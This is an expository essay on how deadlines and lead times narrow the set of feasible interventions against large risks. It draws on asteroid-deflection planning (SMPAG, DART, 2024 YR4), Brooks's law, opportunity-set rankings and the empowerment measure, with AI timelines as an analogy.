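# How the set of available interventions changes as the time to act shrinks

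## Deadlines, lead times and the set of possible interventions

Most ways of reducing a large danger take time, because governments have to raise money and engineers have to build things. When the danger has a date, some of this work will finish too late to help. Planners in asteroid defence, flood protection and international crises have to ask what they can still do as the date gets closer. People who work on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question, but nobody knows the date.

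Asteroids are the plainest example, because astronomers can calculate when one will hit and engineers have described the possible responses. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid 100 metres across, which could devastate up to thousands of square kilometres, two years before impact. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report by a US National Research Council committee, estimates that designing, building and launching a space mission generally takes more than five years. A spacecraft could still ram the asteroid and push it off course, but only if it could launch within about six months of the discovery, so in practice it would have to be built beforehand. The committee thought that one such spacecraft might be enough. A nuclear explosive might also work, but getting one onto a rocket in under a year would be very hard, and the committee wanted more research on such cases. If neither option worked,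 governments would work out where the asteroid was going to land and move people away.

With twenty years, the same rock is much easier to deal with. A probe can measure it first. Several impactors can follow, spaced out so that engineers see what each one has done before the next arrives, with a nuclear device in reserve and evacuation plans in case everything fails. Even twenty years is too short for some interventions, though. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and tows it with its own very faint gravity. The committee's schedule for towing a 100-metre rock allows a little under ten years for building and travelling, ten years for towing, and more than twenty years for the small change in the orbit to add up. With twenty years, a tractor could only make fine corrections after an impactor had done most of the deflection.

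### The terms

An *intervention*, or option, is a course of action that could reduce a risk or improve its outcome. Its *lead time* runs from the decision to go ahead until the action takes effect. The *deadline* is the moment after which the intervention can no longer change the outcome, and the *horizon* is the time between now and the deadline. The *feasible set* contains every intervention that can still take effect by the deadline, which means every intervention with L ≤ D − t, where L is the lead time, D the deadline and t the present. Each intervention therefore has a *latest start date*, D − L, after which it leaves the feasible set.

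Lead times tend to be longer than they first look. In 2024 the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which the world's space agencies coordinate their plans for asteroid threats, began an exercise about an invented asteroid due to hit the Earth in April 2041. *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the planners assumed it would take at least three years to design, build and launch a probe that would fly past the asteroid, and at least five for one that would stay beside it and study it properly, not counting travel time. They recommended starting design work on both in October 2024. In the scenario the flyby happened in April 2028, and the second probe could arrive in the summer of 2032 at the earliest, so it would take almost eight years from the start of design work just to get a good measurement.

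The decision to act can also be slow, which is why the National Research Council's committee counted warning time from that decision rather than from discovery. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes a 2024 exercise with fourteen years' warning, in which many participants wanted a closer look at the asteroid as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would pay for one until the risk was more definite. The newest such scenario, *The 2027 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario Epoch 1*, presents the same difficulty. It comes from CNEOS, the NASA centre that calculates asteroid orbits, and its fictional asteroid has a 19% chance of hitting in July 2038. No one could be sure before February 2027, so a government that insisted on certainty would spend at least half a year of its twelve years waiting.

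Different interventions against the same risk can have different deadlines. The asteroid Apophis will pass close to the Earth in 2029. According to MIT News' *How to deflect an asteroid*, early observations suggested that it might then go through a "keyhole", a small region of space where the Earth's gravity would bend its path towards a collision in 2036. (Later observations ruled this out.) Steering an asteroid around a keyhole takes a much smaller push than steering it around a planet. So the deadline for a small push would have been 2029, while the deadline for an evacuation would have been 2036.

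A 100-metre asteroid would cause a regional disaster. A *transformative risk* is one whose outcome would change the world on the scale of civilisation, and its deadline is much less clear. In the research organisation Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord plans around the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough, for example, to double the global rate of technological progress. He chooses that point because many plans need to produce results before then, and later events would probably disrupt those that don't. This deadline is less strict than an asteroid impact, because a plan that matures a year after transformative AI arrives may still do some good, whereas a spacecraft sent to deflect an asteroid is useless if it arrives a day after the impact.

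### Comparison and countdown

People often conflate two meanings of "less time". One is a *comparison* between a world where the deadline is near and another where it is far off. The other is a *countdown* within a single world, where people act, learn or delay as the deadline approaches.

A 2021 exercise allows a comparison of the options for the same asteroid and impact date under two warning times. In the exercise, the fictional asteroid was discovered in April 2021, six months before it was due to hit central Europe. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2021), in *Planetary Defense Conference 2021 Asteroid Impact Exercise*, concluded that nobody could have launched a spacecraft in time with the rockets and factories of the day, which left only disaster planning on the ground. Chodas and Wheeler (2021), in *Asteroid 2021 PDC Detected by Radar*, considered a more sensitive survey, which would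 almost certainly have spotted the asteroid in 2014. With seven years' warning, a scouting mission or a simple impactor would have been feasible.

The feasible set of interventions depends on earlier preparation as well as on the time left. In SMPAG's exercise, planners had thirteen years left by the end of April 2028, down from sixteen and a half, but in several respects they were better off. They had narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's size from 50–280 metres to 147–155 metres. They also had a second probe under construction, due to arrive before October 2032, when the asteroid would next pass near the Sun and a push would be most effective. A team that discovered the same asteroid in April 2028 and started from nothing would also have thirteen years, but if such a probe takes five years to build and launch, the team could not have one in space before 2033 and would miss the best opportunity.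 The National Research Council's committee estimated that designing and testing the critical parts of a nuclear mission in advance could cut the delay between decision and launch by a factor of perhaps as much as 100.

A threat can also be ruled out before the deadline for acting on it. In 2025 mission designers were working out launch dates for spacecraft that might break up 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that had some chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. The best scouting missions would have had to launch in late 2028, which left about three years to build them. According to Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, telescope observations from February 2026 rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

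Comparisons are harder with AI because the worlds differ in more than the date. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the president, companies and technology to be roughly those of today. If it arrives in 2035, other companies may be in the lead, unemployment may be in double digits, and China's chip industry may have overtaken its rivals. If the 2035 world offers more ways to reduce the risk, some of that advantage may come from the extra seven years and some from political changes. Someone living through those years would be certain to get the extra time, but the political changes might not happen.

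### Number, value and leverage

Once the horizon is settled, a feasible set can be judged by how many options it contains, how good the best one is, and how much a given amount of effort achieves. These three measures do not necessarily fall together as the time to act shrinks.

SMPAG's study of an invented asteroid shows that delay can reduce the number of options without weakening the most powerful one. The planners studied four ways of moving the asteroid: impactors, nuclear explosives, a laser that vaporises material from the surface, and an ion beam, in which a spacecraft flies alongside and pushes gently with its engine exhaust. The ion beam needs years at the asteroid. In the planners' main version it started in 2032, and by 2037 it would have little time left to work. Cano and colleagues report that the nuclear option could deflect the asteroid completely in 2032, 2034 or 2037, at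 any plausible mass and in either direction, and that limits appeared only in 2039.

That entry may not be the best one. SMPAG (2025) called nuclear devices politically and legally fraught, and a government that refuses to use them has lost many of its options by 2037. The choice also depends on how success is measured. For the 2021 scenario, Wheeler and colleagues also calculated that a nuclear mission, if a rocket had been standing ready, would have cut the chance of an impact from 5% to about 1.8%, but would have reduced the average number of people affected by only about a fifth. The largest asteroids consistent with the observations accounted for most of the expected harm, and they were too big for the mission to deal with.

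*Leverage* is the expected effect of a given effort if a particular deadline holds. It can rise even as options disappear. When astronomers first found the 2021 asteroid, the possible impact zone stretched across two thirds of the globe, so an hour spent on an evacuation plan for any one Austrian town would very probably have been wasted. Six days before impact, radar had narrowed the point of impact to within 23 kilometres, near where Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic meet. By then almost the only options left were to evacuate and shelter people, but planners could spend that hour on the area at risk. A short horizon is still not desirable, because seven years' warning might have made evacuation unnecessary.

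Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* made a more general version of this point, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early work can easily go to the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He also thought it plausible that early work of another kind, such as recruiting people or correcting a movement's direction, was worth ten times as much, since its effects have longer to build up. These are one philosopher's guesses, offered without data, but they are enough to show that whether early work is worth more or less than later work depends on the kind of work.

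### Why the question matters for the long-term future

An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Few people work on these risks, and they have limited money, so they must choose between projects that pay off soon and projects that take years. Ord's examples of slower projects include founding a research field, writing a book, finishing a doctorate and rising through the ranks of a government. Someone doing one of these is not available for quicker work in the meantime. Nobody knows how much time they have, and Ord's own forecast for when transformative AI will arrive ranges from three years to a hundred. He does not think they can wait to find out, because by the time the uncertainty clears it will be too late for anything except "the most knee-jerk responses".

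Whether the outcome is permanent also matters. A region can rebuild after an asteroid impact, and flood planners who build a wall too low can learn from the mistake. But if the outcome is extinction, or a world order that nobody can undo, a good idea that arrives too late cannot help.

Some work also has to happen in sequence, which limits how far money can make up for lost time. Ord called this serial depth and compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be in place before work on the next can start. He was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested sequences of a couple of years at most, and if research on existential risks is similar, a ten-year horizon rules out much less than one might fear.

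If the list of interventions and their lead times are fixed, the number of available options can never rise as time shrinks, because anything that fits into two years also fits into twenty. Real lists change, and options expire at different times, sometimes before anyone notices. After the 2024 exercise, NASA recommended working out when officials must decide in order to keep later options open, and writing down criteria for when a mission is no longer viable, which suggests that nobody had done either to its satisfaction.

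New options also appear. In 2010 the National Research Council's committee judged that none of the methods it considered was ready for use at short notice. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft rammed a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so that method has now been demonstrated once.

The options that disappear as time runs out may be ones that nobody would have picked. For an asteroid more than a kilometre across, the committee saw no practical method except nuclear explosives, short of a fleet of a hundred or more heavy impactors. A planner who no longer has time to use a gravity tractor on such an asteroid is therefore no worse off.

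## Which interventions a deadline removes

A planner might have six ways to reduce a risk, with lead times of half a year, one, two, four, seven and twelve years. The planner can use five of them if the deadline is ten years away, but only the three quickest if it is two years away, and the two-year option is then available only if work on it starts immediately.

Write Lᵢ for the lead time of option i and T for the horizon. The number of options left is

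N(T) = the number of options i for which Lᵢ ≤ T,

so N(10) = 5 and N(2) = 3. N falls in steps. As a ten-year horizon runs down, nothing happens for the first three years. Then the latest start date of the seven-year option passes, the four-year option goes three years later, and the other three all disappear within the last two years. A planner who checked the list after two and a half years would find it unchanged and might see no reason to hurry, six months before losing the seven-year option.

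Planners can also combine options. The three options that fit into two years give 2³ − 1 = 7 ways of using at least one, and the five that fit into ten years give 31. Cutting the horizon from ten years to two therefore removes two fifths of the options but more than three quarters of the combinations. These figures assume that all the options can run at the same time. If a single team must carry them out one after another, the lead times add up, and only 4 of the 7 combinations fit into two years and 22 of the 31 into ten.

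### When the dates are uncertain

Planners rarely know the deadline or the lead times exactly. Each option then counts by its probability of finishing in time, and the expected number of options is the sum of those probabilities:

E[N] = Σ P(Lᵢ ≤ T).

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two years or ten years away. The third column of the table gives each option's chance of finishing in time. The last column also assumes an even chance that each option takes twice as long as planned.

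| Planned lead time (years) | Latest start if the deadline is in ten years | Chance of finishing, deadline in two or ten years | Same, if the work may take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | in 9.5 years | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | in 9 years | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | in 8 years | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | in 6 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | in 3 years | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 | two years ago | 0 | 0 |
| Expected number | | 4 | 3.5 |

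The average of two and ten is six, and N(6) is also 4, so a planner who used the average horizon would get the right total. But they would treat the four-year option as safe and the seven-year option as hopeless, when each has an even chance.

Expected numbers can be added even when the options succeed or fail together, but their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied to find the chance that all of them succeed. If the work always takes as long as planned, the four-year and seven-year options each have a probability of one half of finishing in time. The probability that both finish is also one half, not a quarter, because both succeed if the deadline is ten years away and both fail if it is two. So someone relying on the four-year option gets no protection against an early deadline by adding the seven-year one.

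### Can more time remove options?

If the list of interventions is fixed, having more time cannot reduce the number available, because any intervention that fits into a shorter horizon also fits into a longer one. If N(T) is the number available with time T, then N(T₁) ≤ N(T₂) whenever T₁ ≤ T₂. The same holds when lead times are uncertain, because the probability that intervention i's lead time Lᵢ is at most T cannot fall as T grows. More time also cannot make the best available option worse, since a planner could still pick whatever they would have picked with less time.

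The result assumes that nothing expires before its latest start date, that finished work does not decay, and that waiting is free. To relax these assumptions, give each option an arrival date aᵢ, before which nobody can start it, an expiry date eᵢ, after which nobody can start it any more, and a period sᵢ for which its effect lasts. With t as the present and D as the deadline, an option that has not already expired is useful when

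max(t, aᵢ) + Lᵢ ≤ D ≤ eᵢ + Lᵢ + sᵢ.

The left-hand side is the old condition, with a delay added for options that have not arrived yet. The right-hand side is new and rules out deadlines that are too far off. Suppose the three quickest options are emergency measures that a government has to begin within a year and that wear off three years after they take effect. Even if the government starts the two-year measure as late as it can, the measure takes effect in year three and has worn off by year six. Extending the horizon from two years to ten therefore reduces the number of useful options from three to two, the four-year and seven-year ones.

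A planner loses an option entirely when it will soon expire and its effects would fade too early. If the effects last, the planner can use the option now, before it expires. If the effects fade but the option stays available, the planner can save it for later, as long as there is money to keep it ready. A planner who cannot pay to keep a team and its equipment ready for eight years loses the option anyway.

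The list of options can appear to grow during a countdown if new ones arrive that the planner did not foresee. Six years into a ten-year horizon, four of the five original options remain. If engineers have meanwhile invented two more with one-year lead times, the planner has six. Had the planner known these inventions were coming, the original list would have had seven options and would have shrunk to six.

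### Steps that have to follow one another

A lead time usually comes from a series of steps, some of which cannot begin until others have finished. For a flood barrier, surveyors might spend a year studying the riverbed. Engineers then take two years to design the barrier, while officials take one year to buy the land. Builders need both the design and the land before they can start, and they take three years. Testing takes another year. These steps add up to eight years of work, but the barrier is ready after seven because the land purchase happens during the design.

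Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the *critical path*. Here it is the survey, the design, the construction and the testing. Buying the land in six months would save no time, because the purchase isn't on that path. Finishing the design in one year would cut the lead time to six years, which would make the barrier feasible again if the horizon were six and a half years. The land purchase would then be on a critical path too, so speeding up the design further would achieve nothing on its own. Ord's "serial depth" is the same constraint applied to research.

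Extra people help only when a step can be split into parts that several people can do at once. Even then, they may not help much. Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because training them takes time from the people already doing the work.

Whether this happens depends on how long the training takes compared with the time left. Suppose four engineers have four months of work to do, which is sixteen person-months. Their manager adds four newcomers, who contribute nothing for the first m months and take up half the engineers' time. During the training the team gets through two person-months of work a month, and afterwards eight. The project then takes

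m + (16 − 2m)/8 = 2 + 0.75m months.

If training takes one month, the team finishes in 2.75 months instead of four. If it takes two months, the team finishes in 3.5 months. If it takes three, the team finishes in 4.25 months, later than if the manager had hired nobody. The formula also leaves out coordination. Four people form six pairs who may need to talk to each other, and eight people form 28.

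Large projects can also grow only so fast. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can sustain a staff increase of about 30% a year, according to the endnotes to Brooks's book (online as O'Reilly's *Notes and References*). At that rate, doubling the staff takes over two and a half years, which is too long for anyone with a two-year horizon. F. J. Corbató of MIT, also cited in the notes, estimated that a long project should expect to lose a fifth of its people each year, so some of the training time goes to their replacements.

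The evidence for Brooks's law is mixed, and much of it concerns a slightly different question, how team size affects productivity. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, using a very large set of projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which revisits their work, their models consistently showed that individual developers were less productive in larger teams. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues the opposite, that the output of open-source projects grows faster than the number of people working on them. The choice of projects may explain some of the disagreement. One side used 58 projects from the hundred most popular on GitHub, each with more than fifty active developers, while the other sampled at random. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which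 output did grow faster than the team, but the effect began to weaken once a team had more than ten members.

A larger team can produce more in total even if each person produces less, so lower productivity per person doesn't show that extra people delay a project. If ten people each do 80% as much as each of five people did, the team produces 60% more. Schedules are more direct evidence, and the estimation company QSM compared them using its own data on software projects. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* reports that projects with large teams did not, on the whole, take notably longer than average. Extra staff helped somewhat on small projects, but the advantage had disappeared by about 100,000 lines of code, and on large projects the more dramatic effects were on quality and cost. However, QSM compared large teams with small ones, not projects that had added people late with projects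 that hadn't.

McConnell (1999) recounts in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* that Brooks later called his law only "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". McConnell also cites a British study in which about half the managers of badly overrun projects tried adding staff. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer rejects the folk version of the law and prefers an older software engineering finding that each project has a shortest possible schedule. That finding seems the better guide for planning against a deadline. Adding people early can bring an option's lead time down towards its minimum, but if that minimum is longer than the time left, hiring will not keep the option available.

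### What counts as one option

The count N(T) depends on how finely the planner divides the list of options. If someone splits the two-year option into four variants that differ only slightly, there are now eight options at ten years and six at two years. The shorter horizon then seems to remove a quarter of the options instead of two fifths, even though the danger hasn't changed. People who know quick measures in detail and slow ones only in outline will tend to make this mistake without noticing.

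Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three rules for deciding which of two sets offers more. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give them as follows:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
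- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them ranks higher.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three rules is by number of options, even though each rule sounds harmless. With four different options a, b, c and d, the sets {a} and {c} tie, so adding b to both means that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The sets {b} and {d} also tie, so adding c to both means that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, whatever the options are. The same steps work for larger sets, and the second rule ranks a set with more options above one with fewer.

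Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought this result naive. The economist James Foster traced it mainly to the rule that all sets with a single option rank equally. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), he replaced the other two rules with milder versions and found that the only possible rankings were still based on the number of options, though in some of them options beyond a certain number added nothing.

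The economist Amartya Sen objected to the same rule. He argued that someone allowed only to hop home on one leg has less effective freedom than someone allowed only to walk. The objection is even stronger for a planner. Against an asteroid more than a kilometre across, the rule would rank a set containing only a gravity tractor equal to a set containing only a nuclear device, although the tractor could not deflect it enough.

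One repair is to count an option only if some reasonable person would think it strictly the best in the set. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden explored this idea before Pattanaik and Xu and found that it clashes with the rule that all single-option sets offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers x to y. Adding x to {y} then increases freedom, so {x, y} offers more freedom than {y}. But adding y to {x} makes no difference, so {x, y} offers the same freedom as {x}, which by the rule offers the same freedom as {y}. So {x, y} would have to offer more freedom than itself.

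Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting groups of similar options instead of individual ones, so the four variants of the two-year measure would count as one group. But, as van Hees points out in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, this method doesn't account for how different the groups are from one another.

Counting the available options is still useful when a planner knows their lead times but nothing about their quality. It also extends to uncertain deadlines. Foster suggested letting an option belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1, and conjectured that, under similar rules, each option would contribute some increasing function of that degree. The simplest case is the expected number of options, where an option with an even chance of finishing in time counts as half an option.

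### Valuing flexibility

A planner who knew exactly what was going to happen would need only the best option. The others are worth having because the best one may turn out to be different. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Such a person never regards a set as worse than a part of it, and may prefer two sets together to either one alone. A common way of writing the value of a set A is

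V(A) = Σ pₛ × (value of the best option in A if s happens),

where s stands for a possible future, including the preferences people may have by then, and pₛ for its probability.

Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to be small or large, and a government can carry out only one response. An impactor would prevent 90% of the harm from a small asteroid and none from a large one. An evacuation would prevent 40% in either case. The government can expect to prevent 45% of the harm if only the impactor is available, 40% if only the evacuation is, and 65% if both are and it learns the asteroid's size before choosing. Adding a second, almost identical impactor to the first would prevent practically no further harm, even though it would add one option, just as the evacuation does.

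The government gets the full benefit only if it learns the asteroid's size while it can still start either option. If it learns later, it has to choose without knowing the size, and the figure drops back to 45%. The number of feasible options is the same in both cases.

Kreps's approach handles duplicates well, but its results depend on which possible futures are listed. If the list leaves out a failed launch, the second impactor looks worthless even though it might be a good backup. The approach also assumes that extra options do no harm, which may be false if they take money to maintain or time to compare.

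Foster notes that a version by Kenneth Arrow, which gives each possible preference a probability, can produce the same ranking as a bare count when every ordering of the options is equally likely. Each extra option then adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose n options are ranked from 1 for the worst to n for the best, and the planner has no idea which are good. If k of them are available, the average rank of the best available option is k(n + 1)/(k + 1). With six options in all, that is about 5.83 if five are available and 5.25 if three are. Cutting the horizon from ten years to two, which reduces the available options from five to three, therefore removes 40% of them but lowers the expected rank of the best one by only 10%. This assumes that slow options are no better on average than quick ones, and the loss is greater if they tend to be better.

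### Counting outcomes instead of options

Another approach comes from research on artificial agents. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more possible moves, but two different moves can have the same effect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, therefore looked at the results of actions. They defined an agent's *empowerment* over n steps as

𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

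where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses afterwards. I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much the later sensation reveals about the earlier actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment concerns what the agent could do and not what it does.

*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that if every action has one certain result, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. It describes a maze in which an agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, but even without walls these lead to only 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of about 5.9 bits.

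If every combination of the six interventions, including none, leads to a different outcome, a two-year horizon offers 8 outcomes, or 3 bits, and a ten-year horizon offers 32, or 5 bits. These values match N(2) and N(10). If two of the three quick options have identical effects, alone or together, the two-year horizon offers only 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, because the duplicate adds nothing. Unreliability reduces empowerment more than it reduces an expected count. An option that works half the time, and otherwise changes nothing, adds half an option to the expected count but only about 0.32 bits of empowerment.

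Empowerment depends on where the agent could be after exactly n steps, so more time can mean less empowerment even when the agent's freedom has not changed. Imagine someone who has to leave home through one of two doors and come back on the next step. After an odd number of steps they could be in either of two places, but after an even number they are always at home. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, objected that the choice of n is arbitrary and that the measure may never converge as n grows. They preferred a measure based on how well an agent could achieve its goals, which is closer to Kreps's approach. A deadline makes the choice of n less arbitrary, but it makes sense to count everything achievable by the deadline, not only what is achievable at the last moment.

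Empowerment also does not measure whether the outcomes are good. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that tries to maximise it will not seek out a desirable state that leaves few further options. A planner who followed it strictly might keep other outcomes within reach by putting off the seven-year option until its latest start date had passed. Empowerment covers only what the agent can sense, so prevention whose effects nobody can observe does not increase it.

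*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the idea that empowerment prepares an agent for goals it does not know yet, by proving that more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average reward. In the proof, an agent has a set of learned skills and is then given a random goal, which favours no state over any other. When the number of states is finite, the average reward from the best skill is at least I/(c√(2π)), where I is the information the skills convey about the agent's future state and c is about 0.8.

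Higher empowerment does not guarantee a better position. In one example, an agent can reach either of two states reliably from one starting point, or aim at any of three states less reliably from another. Empowerment is higher at the first starting point, but the agent adapts better to unknown goals from the second. Near-duplicate outcomes are again a problem when states vary continuously. An agent's empowerment can grow without limit while its ability to adapt shrinks towards zero, because it may have any number of distinguishable outcomes that are so close together that they are worth almost the same.

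The guarantee also fails when some outcomes matter much more than others, as they usually do for someone trying to prevent a disaster. Thirty-two distinct futures are of little use to that person if the disaster happens in all of them.

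## Why the same result takes more effort later

A spacecraft that reaches an asteroid a month before impact has arrived in time, but by then the asteroid may need a far harder push than the spacecraft can give. An option with lead time L is therefore available only if it meets two conditions:

L ≤ T and F(T − L) ≤ Fmax.

T is the horizon, L is the lead time, F(T − L) is the effort required when the option takes effect with time T − L left, and Fmax is the greatest effort anyone can apply, or apply safely. If F rises as time runs out, the option must start earlier than its lead time alone would require. Suppose a spacecraft takes five years to build and fly, and its push is strong enough only if applied at least three years before the impact. Work on it must then start at least eight years before the impact, although the lead time is only five.

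How quickly the effort rises depends on the danger. The effort can grow in inverse proportion to the time left, jump at a particular date, or double every few days.

### Pushing an asteroid

The Earth travels the length of its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on course to hit it will usually miss if it arrives ten minutes early or late. A small push along the asteroid's path can change its arrival time by that much if the push comes early enough.

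Suppose the asteroid's orbit is a circle and a push speeds it up by a small fraction, Δv/v. This widens the orbit by twice that fraction. The time for one trip round the Sun grows with the orbit's size to the power 3/2, so it increases by three times the fraction. The asteroid therefore falls behind schedule, even though the push was forwards, and after a time t it is about 3 × Δv × t behind. Ketema (2016), in *Asteroid Deflection Using a Spacecraft in Restricted Keplerian Motion*, gives a general formula that reduces in this case to

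shift = 3 × Δv × t × sin ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the asteroid's path around the Sun and its path as seen from the Earth. The angle matters because moving an asteroid along its line of approach does not make it miss.

Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years ahead shifts it by up to 9,500 kilometres. With five years left, the same shift takes two centimetres per second. The National Research Council's committee wanted a safety margin of 15,000 kilometres and estimated that this would take around one centimetre per second ten years ahead. The formula for a circular orbit gives a higher figure, 1.6 centimetres per second, because a well-timed push on an elongated orbit shifts the asteroid further.

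Delay affects slow methods more. If a gravity tractor pulls with a constant acceleration A for all the time left, t, the shift is at most 3/2 × A × t², because the early part of the pull has the longest to act. Halving the time quadruples the acceleration needed for the same shift. Ketema's design is meant to increase the force by moving the spacecraft back and forth along a short stretch of orbit close to the asteroid.

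The committee sorted its four methods by the size of the asteroid and the warning time:

| Method | Asteroids it suits best | Warning it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and shelter | The smallest and the largest | Can be very short, for any size |
| Slow push or pull | Fewer than a tenth of medium-sized ones | Usually decades |
| Impactors | Most medium-sized ones | Years to decades |
| Nuclear explosives | Large ones, and medium-sized ones found late | Years to decades |

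The committee estimated that with forty years' warning, about ten impactors of ten tonnes each could strike thirty years before the collision date and divert an asteroid some 750 metres across. With ten years' warning and an urgent programme to launch ten spacecraft in four or five years, the largest asteroid that could be diverted might be 500 metres across. With one or two years' warning, it might be 100 metres.

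These limits fall more slowly than the time does, because an asteroid's mass grows with the cube of its diameter. Cutting the time to an eighth only halves the diameter of the largest asteroid the same impactors can deflect. In the ten-year case, the impactors would have about five years to work instead of thirty, so the limit should fall by a factor of about 1.8 by this relationship, though the committee's round figures give 1.5.

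The committee thought that preparing a nuclear mission in advance might cut the launch delay by as much as a hundredfold. Launching earlier also reduces the push required, because the push has more time to take effect.

### What DART added

An impactor throws debris off the asteroid, and the recoil adds to the push. Engineers write β for the total push divided by the push from the spacecraft alone. In 2010 the committee expected β to lie between 1 and 10 and considered it a major uncertainty. Without knowing β, planners could not tell how many impactors to build.

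In 2022, DART hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. According to NASA, the impact shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by 33 minutes and changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. To measure the change in speed, researchers led by Rahil Makadia combined years of older data with 22 timings, mostly by volunteers, of stars disappearing as the asteroid passed in front of them. Their paper, *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026), puts β for the pair at 2.0 ± 0.3.

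In *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the debris from images and reached almost the same figure, 2.04 ± 0.19. In their representative reconstruction, material thrown off faster than a metre per second made up only 4% of the debris but supplied 71% of the extra push on Dimorphos, so a bright plume is a poor guide to how well an impact has worked.

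A β of 2 means that an impactor can produce the same deflection with half the mass it would need without recoil, or with half as much time left. But DART weighed only about 580 kilograms. Didymos and Dimorphos together have nearly 200 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the impact had little effect on the pair's path around the Sun. The same impact on a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would change its speed by two or three millimetres per second. By the simple formula, the asteroid would then take fifty to eighty years to shift by 15,000 kilometres. With a ten-tonne impactor at the same speed and β, it would take three to five years.

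One impact does not determine β for other kinds of asteroids, and the damage to Dimorphos is a reason for caution about hitting harder. Images from the European spacecraft Hera show a crater covering nearly the whole side that DART struck, according to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (November 2026). Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders are floating around it and Didymos, the asteroid it orbits.

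### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Sometimes the asteroid, rather than the rocket, limits how much force can be used. A deflection left too late may need a push so strong that it would break the asteroid into large pieces, some still on course to hit Earth.

In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated when this would happen for a real asteroid. At the time, 2024 YR4 had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon on 22 December 2032. The impact could have thrown up enough debris to raise the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit up to a thousandfold for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites.

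The asteroid's possible positions crossed the Moon along a line 2,628 kilometres long. In the worst case, a mission would have to move the asteroid the full length of that line. This would take a velocity change of 0.22 centimetres per second in November 2028, when the asteroid passes closest to the Sun, but 310 centimetres per second about fifty days before impact.

The time left shrinks by a factor of about 30 between those dates, but the push needed grows by a factor of about 1,400. The simple formula, in which the push grows only as fast as the time shrinks, underestimates this increase for two reasons. The first is the shape of the orbit. 2024 YR4 moves nearly five times as fast at its closest point to the Sun as at its furthest, and the same push shifts the asteroid further if applied when it is moving fast. For the push in November 2028, the simple formula predicts a shift of under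 900 kilometres, about a third of what Barbee and colleagues calculated.

The other reason is that the formula assumes there is time for the change in the orbit to build up. An asteroid pushed forwards runs ahead at first and falls behind only later, because its new orbit takes longer to complete. On a circular orbit lasting one year, the two effects cancel about 74 days after the push. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) finds that at very short notice the best direction for a push depends on the time left and the orbit, so a planner can recover some of the loss by pushing in another direction, though the push still has to be larger.

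As a rule of thumb, Barbee and colleagues allowed a push of at most a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose material would leave it for good. For an asteroid of the median estimated mass, that is 0.34 centimetres per second. The table gives their last dates for deflecting it with one nuclear explosion. (Elsewhere in the paper, dates read from a graph run about a month later.)

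| Distance to move the asteroid | Lightest plausible mass | Median mass | Heaviest plausible mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full line | Never possible | February 2029 | June 2029 |
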